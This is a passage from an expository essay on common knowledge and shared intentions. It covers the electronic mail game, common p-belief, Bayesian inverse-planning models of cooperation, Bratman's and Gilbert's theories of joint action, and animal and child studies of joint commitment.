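It would be absurd to advise the generals never to attack, however many messages they exchange. Lederman imagines generals who exchange seventeen messages, stay in camp, and then have to tell their queen that seventeen weren't enough. A general who has heard from his colleague several times can reason that any sensible person would attack by now, and attack himself. Rubinstein also found his own result counterintuitive. Lederman cites several laboratory studies of closely related games in which people fairly often chose the equivalent of attacking after only a few messages, on their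 first attempt.

Lederman's solution is to drop the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. He constructs an example with two possible types of Row and two of Column, and names make it easier to follow:

| Player | Thinks the other player is | Goes in after sending at least |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless Row | certainly Nervous Column | 1 message |
| Nervous Column | Reckless Row (60%) or Sensible Row (40%) | 1 message |
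| Sensible Row | Nervous Column (60%) or Calm Column (40%) | 2 messages |
| Calm Column | certainly Sensible Row | 2 messages |

Reckless Row is irrational, because after one message he can expect to lose 0.58 by going in. The others are rational. When Nervous Column has sent one message, she gives Row a 79% chance of going in, which is above two-thirds, mostly because he may be reckless. Sensible Row is just as confident about Column once he has sent two messages. Suppose Sensible Row meets Calm Column. Both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, and both go in after sending two messages. It is enough that Sensible Row thinks he may be facing Nervous Column, who would think she may be facing Reckless Row. Lederman notes that the example can be extended so that the players have any finite number of levels of certainty about each other's rationality and still go in.

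He treats the coordinated attack the same way. If the generals are rational and have common belief that they are, they attack only if they have common belief that they will. So someone who sees them attack can conclude either that they had common belief in the attack or that one of the assumptions was false. In the second case, each general may have wondered whether the other was a fanatic who would attack regardless. The attack does not favour the first conclusion over the second.

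The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson suspected that the automatic messages were the problem instead. They showed that if players decide for themselves whether to reply, or have to pay for each message, there are equilibria in which they go in after finitely many messages. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several versions in the laboratory. They found little evidence that either change made players take more notice of the messages, and some results went against the prediction. Sbardolini considers the experiments on the game indecisive. The experiments count against using Rubinstein's result to predict what people will do, but they don't show which of its assumptions is at fault. Lederman has a similar complaint about experiments in which public announcements affect behaviour, since the information's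 being out in the open in the everyday sense would explain the results without infinitely many levels of knowledge.

### Common knowledge for ideal people only

Sbardolini draws a different lesson from the game. He accepts the sceptics' conclusion about ordinary people but thinks that ideally rational people could have common knowledge. Such people would be very different from us, since they would always know how things appear to each other and would never disagree. He bases the claim about disagreement on a theorem of Aumann's. If two people begin with the same probabilities, revise them by the same rule, and have common knowledge of the probabilities they each end up with for some event, those probabilities must be equal. Ordinary people often disagree openly. Some theorists explain this by denying that people begin with the same probabilities, but Sbardolini takes it as further evidence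 that what is public among us is not common knowledge.

Sbardolini also rejects the usual defence of common knowledge as a harmless simplification, like the frictionless plane in physics. As friction decreases, a sliding object behaves more like one on a frictionless plane. But in the electronic mail game, rational players with a thousand levels of knowledge are no closer to going in than players with two, and only infinitely many levels would change what they do. He compares this to the theory of boiling, in which physicists treat the water in a teapot as if it had infinitely many molecules. He concludes that models with common knowledge can explain how coordination is possible but do not predict what ordinary people will do.

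But the sudden jump at infinity may depend on the game's other assumptions. Sensible Row and Calm Column have only finitely many levels of certainty about each other's rationality, and they go in after two messages. Sbardolini grants that Rubinstein's conditions are unrealistic but thinks the jump is important anyway. If he is right, an observer who sees ordinary people coordinate should not consider common knowledge as an explanation.

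### Common p-belief

Other theorists look for a weaker state that ordinary people could have and that their behaviour might indicate. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet made the first systematic study of one such state, *common p-belief*. A group has common *p*-belief of a fact if everyone gives the fact a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives at least that probability to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. This definition still requires infinitely many levels of belief, but each level leaves room for doubt.

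The stag hunt shows how behaviour could indicate this state. Suppose that both hunters weigh up the payoffs in every situation that either of them considers possible. Each knows what he is doing and waits for the stag only if he thinks there is at least a 0.4 chance that his partner will wait too. So whenever both wait, each assigns a probability of at least 0.4 to their both waiting. Because this is true in every such situation, each also assigns a probability of at least 0.4 to the other having this belief, and so on for every higher level of belief. When both hunters wait, they therefore have common 0.4-belief that they are both waiting.

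Common p-belief also explains why messages do so little in the electronic mail game. Once both players have sent a message, they have common p-belief that conditions are good for any *p* up to 9/19, or about 0.47. More messages never raise this figure, because each player still sees only a 9/19 chance that their own last message arrived. To go in, a player needs at least a two-thirds chance of success. If the loss from a failed attempt were 0.5 instead of 2, a one-third chance would be enough, and it would be an equilibrium for both players to go in whenever they had sent at least one message.

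Lederman objects that the arguments for the importance of common p-belief assume common certainty about other things, such as the payoffs and the players' rationality. The sailboat argument casts doubt on common certainty too, and he knows of no convincing argument that assumes only common p-belief. His objection applies to the stag hunt calculation, which assumes that the hunters take each other's rationality for granted at every level. Without that assumption, the observer can infer only what each hunter believed about whether his partner would stay.

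### Lewis's reason to believe

Lewis's own account of common knowledge is about what people have reason to believe, whether or not they actually believe it. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden rebuilt it in 2003 around a relation that Lewis called indication. One state of affairs *indicates* another to someone if having reason to believe the first would give that person reason to believe the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their version, which can be applied to its example of a student who says aloud in class that the instructor will be late again. The remark creates a common reason to believe that he will be late if it meets four conditions:

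1. If the student makes the remark, everyone in the class has reason to believe that she made it.
2. The remark indicates to each of them that everyone has reason to believe that she made it.
3. The remark indicates to each of them that the instructor will be late.
4. Whatever the remark indicates to one of them, each has reason to believe that it indicates to the others as well.

Suppose Ann and Bob are in the class. The remark gives Ann reason to believe that the instructor will be late. It also gives her reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe the remark was made, and that he would draw the same conclusion from it. So she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that the instructor will be late. The remark thus indicates this to Ann as well, and by the fourth condition she can expect it to indicate the same kind of thing to Bob, so the reasoning can continue through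 any number of levels.

Nobody has to work them out. Ann may stop after one step, or take none because she is daydreaming, and still have reason to believe all of it. This answers the worry that finite minds can't hold infinitely many beliefs. It does not obviously answer the sailboat argument, because perfect reasoners with a common reason to believe something would come to have common belief in it, and Lederman denies that even perfect reasoners could. But Lederman counts Lewis as an ally on how to explain behaviour, since Lewis did not think that people need higher-order expectations to coordinate.

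### What an observer could tell apart

An observer can find out how confident people are about each other's actions by varying the payoffs. To find out whether they also respond to what others know, she has to keep the payoffs fixed and vary the information. In the electronic mail game, Row knows that conditions are good whether or not he receives a reply, and he learns from a reply that Column knows it too. If more people in Row's position go in after a reply, their beliefs about Column's knowledge may be affecting their choice, or they may just be treating the reply as a signal to go in.

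Common p-belief is harder to detect. A hunter who has it and a hunter who merely trusts his partner's habits will both stay at their posts, and both will leave once a hare is worth enough. The observer could tell them apart by finding out what each thinks his partner is like. If the first hunter heard that his partner had begun to doubt him, he would have a reason to leave, but the second would still expect his partner to wait as usual.

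An observer cannot tell from any choice in these games whether the players have common knowledge or a large finite number of levels of mutual knowledge. Roman and Columba would press their buttons whether they had two levels, 37 or infinitely many.

A reason to believe is different because the observer can look for it in the setting. She can check whether the student spoke loudly enough for the whole class to hear, whether everyone understood the language, and whether they could see one another listening. If so, they had a common reason to believe the instructor would be late, even if Ann was daydreaming and turned up on time.

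## The view that a shared plan can be inferred as the best explanation

On this view, an observer may be able to tell whether people share a plan even if she cannot tell what they know about each other's knowledge. She treats a shared plan as one of several possible explanations and asks how likely each would have made the behaviour she saw. In Searle's park example, rain and a ballet would each explain why everyone ran to the shelter. If the ground is dry, she can rule out rain and a ballet becomes more probable, although she has learned nothing directly about anyone's thoughts.

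Psychologists and computer scientists call an exact version of this method *inverse planning*. A planning program works out which actions would achieve a goal, and inverse planning works back from actions to the goals and plans that would have produced them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that Alice knew the Mexican truck was there and preferred its food, since she would otherwise have had no reason to walk further.

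To apply this to a group, the observer needs a list of hypotheses about who is planning with whom. She also needs a planner, meaning a calculation of how likely each move would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis *h*:

P(*h* | moves) ∝ P(*h*) × P(first move | *h*) × P(second move | *h*) × …

P(*h*) is the prior, the probability she gave the hypothesis before she saw anything. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability she gives it afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so she works out the right-hand side for every hypothesis and then scales the results to add up to 1.

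Suppose two hunters each make a move that has a probability of 0.8 if they have a joint plan and 0.3 if they have separate plans. The probability of seeing both moves is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under a joint plan and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 under separate plans. If the observer starts with even odds, the posterior probability of a joint plan is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88. If she starts out believing that only one pair in ten hunts together, the posterior probability is about 0.44.

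Planners usually allow for mistakes by means of a noisy choice rule:

P(*a* | *s*, *h*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*, *h*))

Here *a* is a move, *s* is the situation, and *Q* is the total reward that someone acting on hypothesis *h* could expect after making that move. The number β sets how reliably people choose the best move. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best move. If three moves are worth 10, 9 and 8 points, a hunter picks the best one about 67% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

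### Three hunters on a grid

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of this kind for groups of more than two people. With two people, an observer only has to decide whether they are cooperating or competing, but with three, two of them may cooperate to beat the third.

The hypotheses in the model, called Composable Team Hierarchies, combine a few operations:

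- **Best response:** a player does as well as possible for himself, given what he predicts the others will do.
- **Joint planning:** the planner treats several players as a single "team-agent", chooses moves for all of them that maximise their total reward, and gives each player his part.
- **Replacement:** once the behaviour of some players is fixed, the planner treats them as part of the surroundings of the rest, as predictable as a moving obstacle.

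Each hierarchy starts with players who ignore everyone else, for example by moving at random. Best response and replacement alone produce the level-k model, in which a player reasons k steps beyond such a player. Adding joint planning makes it possible to describe a hunter responding to two others who are working together against him.

Shum and colleagues tested the model on a stag hunt in which three hunters chased two stags and two hares on a grid. The hares stayed still, and catching one earned a hunter 1 point. The stags moved away from nearby hunters, so the hunters had to corner them. To catch a stag, at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment, and they split 20 points. The game ended as soon as any animal was caught.

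Thirty-seven people in the United States watched nine scenes from such hunts. At three moments in each scene, they used a slider to rate whether each of the three possible pairs was cooperating. Averaging across people gave 81 judgments, all made before the hunt's outcome was known.

The model started with equal priors and a β of 1, and its probabilities corresponded closely to people's ratings whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or each was hunting alone. A single move often revealed who was working together. In one scene, B and C seemed about to corner a stag when C turned aside for a hare, and people quickly dropped the idea that the two were a team, as the model predicted.

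In another scene, people judged that B and C were together sooner than the model predicted. Raising the model's prior for cooperation brought its predictions closer to people's ratings, so people may have expected cooperation from the start. In general, people's ratings were less confident than the model's and changed more slowly.

Shum and colleagues got a better match when they averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, than when they used only the one that best fitted the moves. Considering several explanations also has practical advantages. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) describes tests of robots that had to infer what another vehicle was trying to do. Robots that relied on a single best guess were overconfident, and sometimes both vehicles entered an intersection at the same time and had to brake. Robots that used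 the full range of probabilities drove more safely there, although they were slightly too cautious in another scenario.

In a second experiment with the same hunting scenes, participants predicted each hunter's next move. Their predictions correlated with the model's at more than 0.7. A level-k model without joint planning did significantly worse. People apparently expected some hunters to act as a team. A model in which every hunter pursues his own interest cannot fully reproduce that expectation, however well he anticipates the others.

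These results show how people judge hunters represented by circles on a screen, but they do not show that people judge real hunters correctly, since the model and the human judges could make the same mistake. The ratings may also have a simpler explanation. Teams in this game had to converge on one square, so a viewer could do fairly well by noticing who was closing in on the same stag. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts to make such shortcuts less useful, and proposed further tests in which teammates would help each other by opening doors or blocking a path.

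### Which rivals are on the list

Each of the two hunters in the worked example may have been following the prey and ignoring the other, with neither a joint plan nor the separate plans that the observer had in mind. Some researchers explain the group hunts of animals by rules this simple. Suppose that prey-following also gives each move a probability of 0.8, and that all the explanations on the list have equal priors.

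| Explanation | Probability of both moves | Posterior without prey-following on the list | Posterior with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Separate plans | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Prey-following | 0.64 | – | 0.47 |

The probability of a joint plan drops from 0.88 to 0.47, although the hunters have done nothing different. With the shorter list, ten rounds of such moves would make a joint plan practically certain, but with the longer one its probability cannot rise above a half, however many rounds the observer sees. The observer has to find a situation in which the explanations predict different things. A hunter who follows the prey runs towards it, while one with a joint plan may run the other way to block its escape. If that detour has a probability of 0.7 under a joint plan and 0.1 under prey-following, seeing it once makes a joint plan seven times as likely as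 prey-following.

A social norm can also explain behaviour that looks like a shared plan. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees one diner after another carry a tray to the far end of the room should not conclude that the diners planned this together. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans to judge stories about norms. In one, Casey watches Bailey leave a tray on the table and then either objects or does not. Participants thought it less likely that people there were expected to return their trays after Bailey left one, but their estimate rose again if Casey asked Bailey to return it.

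A model in which norms affect both desires and actions had a correlation of 0.944 with these judgments, but so did a model without norms. In a second story, about littering, the model with norms did clearly better, with a correlation of 0.934 compared with 0.772 for the model without them. A close match to human judgments is therefore weak evidence for a model until rival models have been tested on the same judgments.

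Some methods for detecting common intentions do not consider such rivals. In *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022) compare agents' actions with the action sequences that lead to landmarks, such as waypoints in a maze. They then group the agents that seem to be heading for the same landmarks and treat each group as having a common intention. This could help find agents that might usefully cooperate. But it would put everyone running to Searle's shelter in one group, whether dancers or picnickers, and would also group two strangers on their way to the Taj Mahal.

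People are more discriminating, as Chen and colleagues found in six experiments with 1,554 participants. In some of their stories, two people at a food truck could share bites of a burrito, get a knife to divide it, or leave without eating. Participants who read that the two had shared bites tended to infer that they were close. They inferred this less strongly if the pair badly wanted the burrito or if a knife was hard to get, because either would also explain the shared bites.

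Chen and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that weighs the pair's desire for the food against the effort of fetching a knife and the discomfort of sharing bites, which is smaller the closer the two people are. In the experiments on judging relationships, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.987 with people's judgments. A simpler model that treated shared bites as a direct sign of closeness correctly predicted the direction of those judgments, but could not explain why hunger or a missing knife affected them.

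An observer can only compare explanations she has thought of. Chen and colleagues used a language model to suggest what else the people in each story could have done. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that automates more of the work by proposing a model of the agents' beliefs and goals and then adjusting it to suit the question. Such programs can suggest more explanations, but the true one may still be missing.

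### One mind for the whole team

Joint planning calculates what a single mind would do if it controlled every member of a team. Real teams have no such mind, so each member has to work out what that mind would want. The *Imagined We* model uses this idea to explain how people cooperate. In the version that *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes, each partner imagines a collective "We" that has beliefs, desires and intentions and directs the partners as if they were its limbs. The partners may imagine slightly different versions of We, but they coordinate smoothly once their versions match. Only public information can enter the imagined mind, so partners communicate to add what they know privately.

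Stacy and colleagues simulated pairs in which only one partner knew which item on a grid was the target. That partner could tell the other either the target's colour or its shape. With nine items on the grid, any true hint fitted at least two. In trials where sending a hint was worthwhile, Imagined We pairs still achieved 71.5% of the best possible result. Pairs whose receivers reasoned only about the choice of words achieved 3.7%, and pairs that considered only which partner should fetch each item achieved 19.4%.

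Partners can also agree on a goal without sending messages. Each infers which shared goal would best explain what the group has done so far, then acts on that inference, which gives the others more evidence. Tang, Stacy and colleagues found in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* that such partners can converge on a joint intention from a random start.

*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) uses a multiplayer hunting game to compare people and Imagined We hunters with hunters that had learned by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. People and Imagined We hunters committed to one prey and hunted well regardless of the number and speed of the prey, but the reward-sharing hunters did not. Human observers thought every member of the successful teams had contributed a lot to the catch, even those far from the prey. Imagined We hunters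 could also hunt alongside people.

This is stronger evidence than a match with onlookers' ratings, because the model had to produce the cooperation itself. But a hunter who just joined the most popular chase might also end up pursuing the same prey as everyone else. It can also be difficult to tell when the plan begins. In a demonstration that accompanies *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, the blue hunter's inference about the team's target at first differed from that of the red and green hunters, and all three agreed only after a while. An observer who thought they had shared a plan from the start to catch a particular prey would have been wrong.

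Another approach, multi-agent plan recognition, begins with a library of plans a team might be following. In *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994) use the example of two agents on military reconnaissance. One moves forward while the other hides and watches for danger, and then they swap. If one heads for a grove of trees, his partner can predict that he will take cover there. Observing a sequence of actions narrows down the possible goals, since a single action usually fits several.

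Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey methods in which the library contains plans for whole teams. One method rules out plans by the number of agents they require, and another infers the current plan from messages that the observer overhears. Even a restricted version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. The observer also cannot recognise a plan that is not in the library.

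Treating the team as a unit makes all these calculations easier, but it leaves out what the members believe about each other. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, acknowledge that they "sidestep" this problem. In their experiment, observers watched a person and a robot fetch one of four coloured gems together, and some also read the person's instruction to the robot. The model's inferences about which gem the team wanted correlated with the observers' at 0.96. But the model treats the person and the robot as a single mind with a single plan, and Ying and colleagues ask why anyone would then need to communicate the plan.

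A high probability of a joint plan is therefore not evidence that the members know they share it. Two hunters might each imagine the same We and do their part, while each believes that the other is only following the prey. They could make the same moves as hunters who understood each other perfectly, and the model would give both pairs the same probability of a joint plan. Philosophers who count common knowledge as part of a shared intention would say that only one of the pairs has a shared plan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their model, which treats a couple as a single planner. They suggest that modelling the partners' beliefs separately may be especially important when one partner acts reluctantly.

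### Inferring goals and rationality together

All the inverse-planning models above assume that people pursue their goals reasonably well, and what an observer infers can depend on how well she assumes they do so. Suppose a hunter can step towards a stag or a hare. The step towards the stag is worth 2 points more to him if he has a joint plan, and the step towards the hare is worth 2 points more if he is hunting alone. An observer who starts with even odds sees him step towards the hare. If she sets β at 1, her probability of a joint plan falls to 0.12. If she sets β at 0.25, her probability falls only to 0.38, because a hunter that careless could easily have stepped towards the hare by mistake while following a joint plan.

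She might hope to infer both his goals and his competence from enough observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all his biases. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner leads from those goals to that behaviour. If a hunter always corners stags, at least four accounts fit perfectly:

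- He wants to catch stags and plans well.
- He wants stags to escape, and his planning is so bad that he always does the opposite of what he should.
- He has no goals, and would make the same moves whatever he wanted.
- He wants to make each of those moves for its own sake.

Watching him in more places does not solve the problem. Reversing both his goals and his planning always leaves his behaviour unchanged, so the first two accounts predict the same behaviour wherever he hunts. Preferring the simplest account does not help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both parts adds only a little to the program, and the last two accounts take little more than a description of the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a realistic account would be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would also have to specify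 the strength of every bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann still see "no reason for despair". People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. With a few such assumptions, an observer might infer the rest. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether a group had a plan even if both had seen everything it did.

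The objection has less force when the observer already knows the payoffs. Shum and colleagues fixed the value of a stag and a hare and assumed the same level of competence throughout, so their model only had to infer who was cooperating with whom. An observer of real hunters would also have to find out what the hunters wanted.

Others can point to practical success. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to make recommendations, which improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The assumption that travellers choose sensibly was good enough for that purpose. But the account with reversed goals and reversed planning makes the same predictions, so only an assumption about what travellers are like can rule it out.

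Later work examines how wrong such assumptions can be before they mislead an observer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for the standard models of behaviour. Most methods also assume that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of waiting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who discount the future in other ways. Their behaviour does not reveal enough about their preferences to identify what would be best for them. For example, a hunter might intend to wait for the stag with his partner but give in and chase a hare once it came close. An observer could easily mistake him for someone who had never joined the plan.

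## The view that shared plans show in how partners treat each other

If two people are hunting a stag and one leaves to chase a hare, his partner's reaction may be better evidence of a shared plan than all their earlier moves. The partner might shout at him, wait for him to come back, or start looking for a hare too. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore rely less on inverse planning than on what people do when a partner struggles, stops or leaves. The behaviour they expect depends on their account of what a shared plan is, and the two best-known accounts differ.

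### Bratman's travellers and Gilbert's walkers

Michael Bratman constructs a shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Five conditions are enough, he argues:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that they get there partly because the other intends it too, which excludes throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
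3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Each will keep this intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman uses these conditions and two rules of sensible planning to derive how the travellers will treat each other. The first rule is to take the steps that one's plans require. If one traveller can't manage her luggage, the other has a reason to help, because her getting on the plane is part of what he intends. The second rule is not to plan things that cannot all happen, so he also has a reason to avoid anything that would stop her from coming. If he fails her by accident, Bratman expects a reaction like "oh darn it!".

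None of the five conditions requires the travellers to owe each other anything. Each may depend on the other simply because the trip would be no fun alone. If they exchanged promises, they also have moral obligations, but Bratman treats these as an addition to the shared intention. He imagines a string quartet whose members, after reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play together, each adjusting to the others' timing.

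Margaret Gilbert puts obligation at the centre of her account of acting together. In the main example in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, tell him to keep walking and rebuke him. A bystander is not obviously in that position. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have got her agreement first.

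Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness for it under conditions of common knowledge. It commits them to pursue a goal "as a body", meaning that together they should act as a single person with that goal would. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each can hold the other to it. The obligation need not be moral. Bank robbers can owe it to each other to carry on with a robbery they ought to stop.

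The two accounts agree about some disturbances and differ about others:

| Disturbance | Bratman | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| A partner is struggling | The other helps, because the partner's success is part of his own plan | The other helps, because he owes it to the partner |
| The partners' detailed plans clash | They adjust | They adjust |
| A partner walks off | The other's intention tends to lapse; he has grounds for protest only if there was a promise or something similar | The other may demand an explanation and rebuke the partner |
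| A partner wants to stop | Asking leave is unnecessary without a promise or something similar | The partner needs the other's agreement |

An observer therefore cannot tell from help and adjustment which account is right, but might be able to tell from protest and leave-taking. Silence is still hard to interpret, though. Gilbert claims only that Marta is *entitled* to rebuke José, and Marta may be too polite to do it. The partners may also have a special understanding. In another of Gilbert's examples, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk and chat for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes without asking Fred.

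Excuses may be better evidence of a shared plan than rebukes. Gilbert points out that people who want to leave a joint activity often say that they *can't* go on, whether or not this is true, because it stops others from trying to keep them there. They would have less need for an excuse if they felt free to leave.

The accounts also disagree about partners who act together towards a goal that neither intends them to reach. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank so that they will give up, while José plans to complain about his knee for the same reason. Gilbert thinks they could still be walking to the bank together, since they are jointly committed to getting there. They do not meet Bratman's first condition, because neither intends that they arrive. An observer who discovered both schemes would still need a theory of shared plans to decide whether Marta and José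 had one.

### Partners who are wrong about each other

Gilbert holds that creating a joint commitment requires common knowledge. Bratman's 1993 account, quoted in *Joint Action Lecture 05*, required common knowledge of the partners' intentions, and his fifth condition is the successor to that requirement. The philosopher Olle Blomberg thinks that Bratman and others who explain joint action through individual intentions should drop the requirement. In *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* (2016), he argues that even without common knowledge, partners can be jointly responsible for what they do and can treat each other as partners and not as tools. He considers three arguments for the requirement and says that two fail and the third relies on premises these philosophers cannot accept. In *An account of Boeschian cooperative behaviour*, he poses a dilemma for them, arguing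 that either the requirement is unnecessary or their theories fail to explain the joint action they are about.

*Lucky joint action* (Schönherr 2018) quotes one of his examples, in which two people, Hector and Celia, build a tower of blocks. Each intends that they build it together. But Hector wrongly believes that Celia has misunderstood him, and that she thinks he only wants to cover the top of each block she puts down. So they have no common knowledge of their intentions. Hector still has no reason to stop, because even if Celia did think this, she would expect him to put blocks on top of hers and would go on building.

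Other mistakes would stop the partners from acting together. Suppose two people both intend to build a house of cards, but one wrongly believes that the other expects him to play blackjack. He will conclude that the other won't bother to start building, so he has no reason to start either. Acting together depends on each expecting the other to do their part.

Julius Schönherr goes further and describes joint actions that common knowledge would have prevented. In one example, Sarah goes jogging with Bob only because she believes he would keep running if it rained. In fact he would go home, but it stays sunny and they finish their run. In another, Ian and Mia promise at the altar to stay together in good times and bad, and neither would have married without believing that both of them meant it. Both are wrong about themselves and each other, but the bad times never come and they are happily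 married for fifty years.

In a third case, two people travel together from Baltimore to Philadelphia. One thinks they are on their way to New York, and the other thinks they are going to Ocean City. If either knew the other's destination, they would fly separately. Schönherr argues that they still go to Philadelphia together, because they support each other on the way as two people would if Philadelphia were their final destination.

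The philosopher Christopher Kutz would disagree, since he holds that partners in a joint action would not change their plans if everyone's intentions became known. Schönherr replies that this would also exclude the jog and the marriage, which seem to be ordinary examples of doing something together. Schönherr's cases are hard for an observer to judge on either view. A film of Sarah and Bob in the sunshine would show a successful jog but give no sign that it depends on the weather. If it rained and Bob went home, that would reveal the limit of his commitment, but it would not show that they had never been jogging together.

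### Hunting without a plan

Hunts by wild animals show how little an observer can learn from smooth teamwork. The primatologist Christophe Boesch studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, which hunt monkeys through the treetops in groups. In his description, one chimpanzee drives the monkeys forward, others block their escape routes, and another gets ahead and waits in ambush. To Boesch, this looked like collaboration, in which each hunter does its part in a common effort and anticipates what the others will do.

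The psychologist Michael Tomasello explains the same hunts without assuming a joint goal. One chimpanzee starts chasing a monkey. A second would gain nothing by following the first, so it goes where the monkey might try to escape, and a third takes the best position left. Each is trying to catch the monkey for itself. They end up surrounding it, and an onlooker sees drivers, blockers and ambushers, although no chimpanzee took on a role for the sake of the group.

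Muro and colleagues (2011), in *Wolf-pack (Canis lupus) hunting strategies emerge from simple rules in computational simulations*, showed that even less is enough to surround prey. Their simulated wolves followed two rules:

- Move towards the prey until you reach the minimum safe distance.
- Once you are close to the prey, move away from other wolves that are also near that distance.

The simulated wolves tracked the prey, chased it and encircled it until it stopped moving. They had no leader and sent no signals, and each needed to know only where the prey and the other wolves were. The circle forms because one rule keeps the wolves at a fixed distance from the prey and another spreads them out. The simulation shows that encirclement is no evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show that real wolves lack plans.

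People can also fit their actions together while treating each other as just part of their surroundings. *Joint Action Lecture 05* describes a table that Ayesha can tilt along one axis and Ahmed along the other. Ayesha wants a ball on the table to hit a red square, while Ahmed wants it to hit a blue cross. Each knows what the other wants and works around it or exploits it. Few people would say that they share a plan. Now suppose that Beatrice and Baldric do exactly the same, except that they happen to have the same target and neither makes use of this. The lecture argues that they don't share a plan either, even though they meet Bratman's 1993 conditions. If this is right, those conditions are not enough for a shared plan, and an observer has to find out whether each treats the other as a partner.

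In large groups, even the members may not know whether they are coordinating. Martens and Roelofs (2019), in *Implicit Coordination*, consider a sudden fall in sales of a brand. The cause may be a change in the weather, an organised boycott, or something in between. After bad publicity, a few customers stop buying, and others stop because they get the impression that people around them are avoiding the brand. One of them might sincerely say that she objects to the company's practices, although she would have kept buying if her neighbours had. To learn that her choice depended on theirs, an observer would have to see what she did when they seemed not to care.

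### Stopping in the middle of a game

Psychologists create such disturbances deliberately. In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken, Chen and Tomasello had children aged 18 and 24 months play with an adult, for example by bouncing a block on a small trampoline that two people had to hold. The adult stopped partway through, and the children often tried to bring the adult back by pointing, speaking or holding out the toy. Three young human-raised chimpanzees never did this in similar games.

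The children may have wanted only to make the block bounce again, and seen the adult as a part of the toy that had stopped working. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) tested this in *Collaborative partner or social tool?* with children aged 21 and 27 months. In some games the child needed the adult to reach the goal, and in others the child could have managed alone. The children encouraged the adult equally often in both. If they had wanted only the result, they would have had no reason to encourage an adult they didn't need. They also encouraged the adult more often when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling.

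These children may have liked company without believing that the adult owed them anything. In *Young children's understanding of joint commitments*, Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009) therefore varied how the game began. In some games the adult and child agreed to play together, while in others the adult joined in with what the child was already doing. When the adult later stopped, the 24 three-year-olds reacted more often, for example by waiting for her or trying to bring her back, if there had been an agreement. The agreement made no difference for the 24 two-year-olds.

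A second experiment reversed the situation by tempting 60 children, half aged three and half aged four, to leave the adult for a more exciting game. The children more often acknowledged that they were leaving, by looking at the adult or handing her the toy, if they had agreed to play with her. Frustration can't explain this, because they were leaving for a better game. If they did it out of politeness, they were more polite to an adult they had an agreement with, which is close to what Gilbert would predict.

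The results for two-year-olds bear on an old objection to Bratman's account. If a shared intention requires intentions about other people's intentions, and knowledge of what they know, toddlers may be unable to have one. Bratman replies that people can have such intentions without being aware of their full content. He also says that his conditions are sufficient for a shared intention but may not be necessary, so a two-year-old who fails to meet them may still have a shared plan.

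### Apes that come back and take leave

Tomasello once gave a workshop paper called "Can two apes walk together?", and Gilbert recalls that his answer was no. More recent work suggests that apes may at least behave like partners when something interrupts them. In *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, Heesen, Genty and colleagues (2020) interrupted bonobos that were grooming each other or busy alone. The bonobos usually resumed what they had been doing, and were more likely to resume a social activity than a solitary one.

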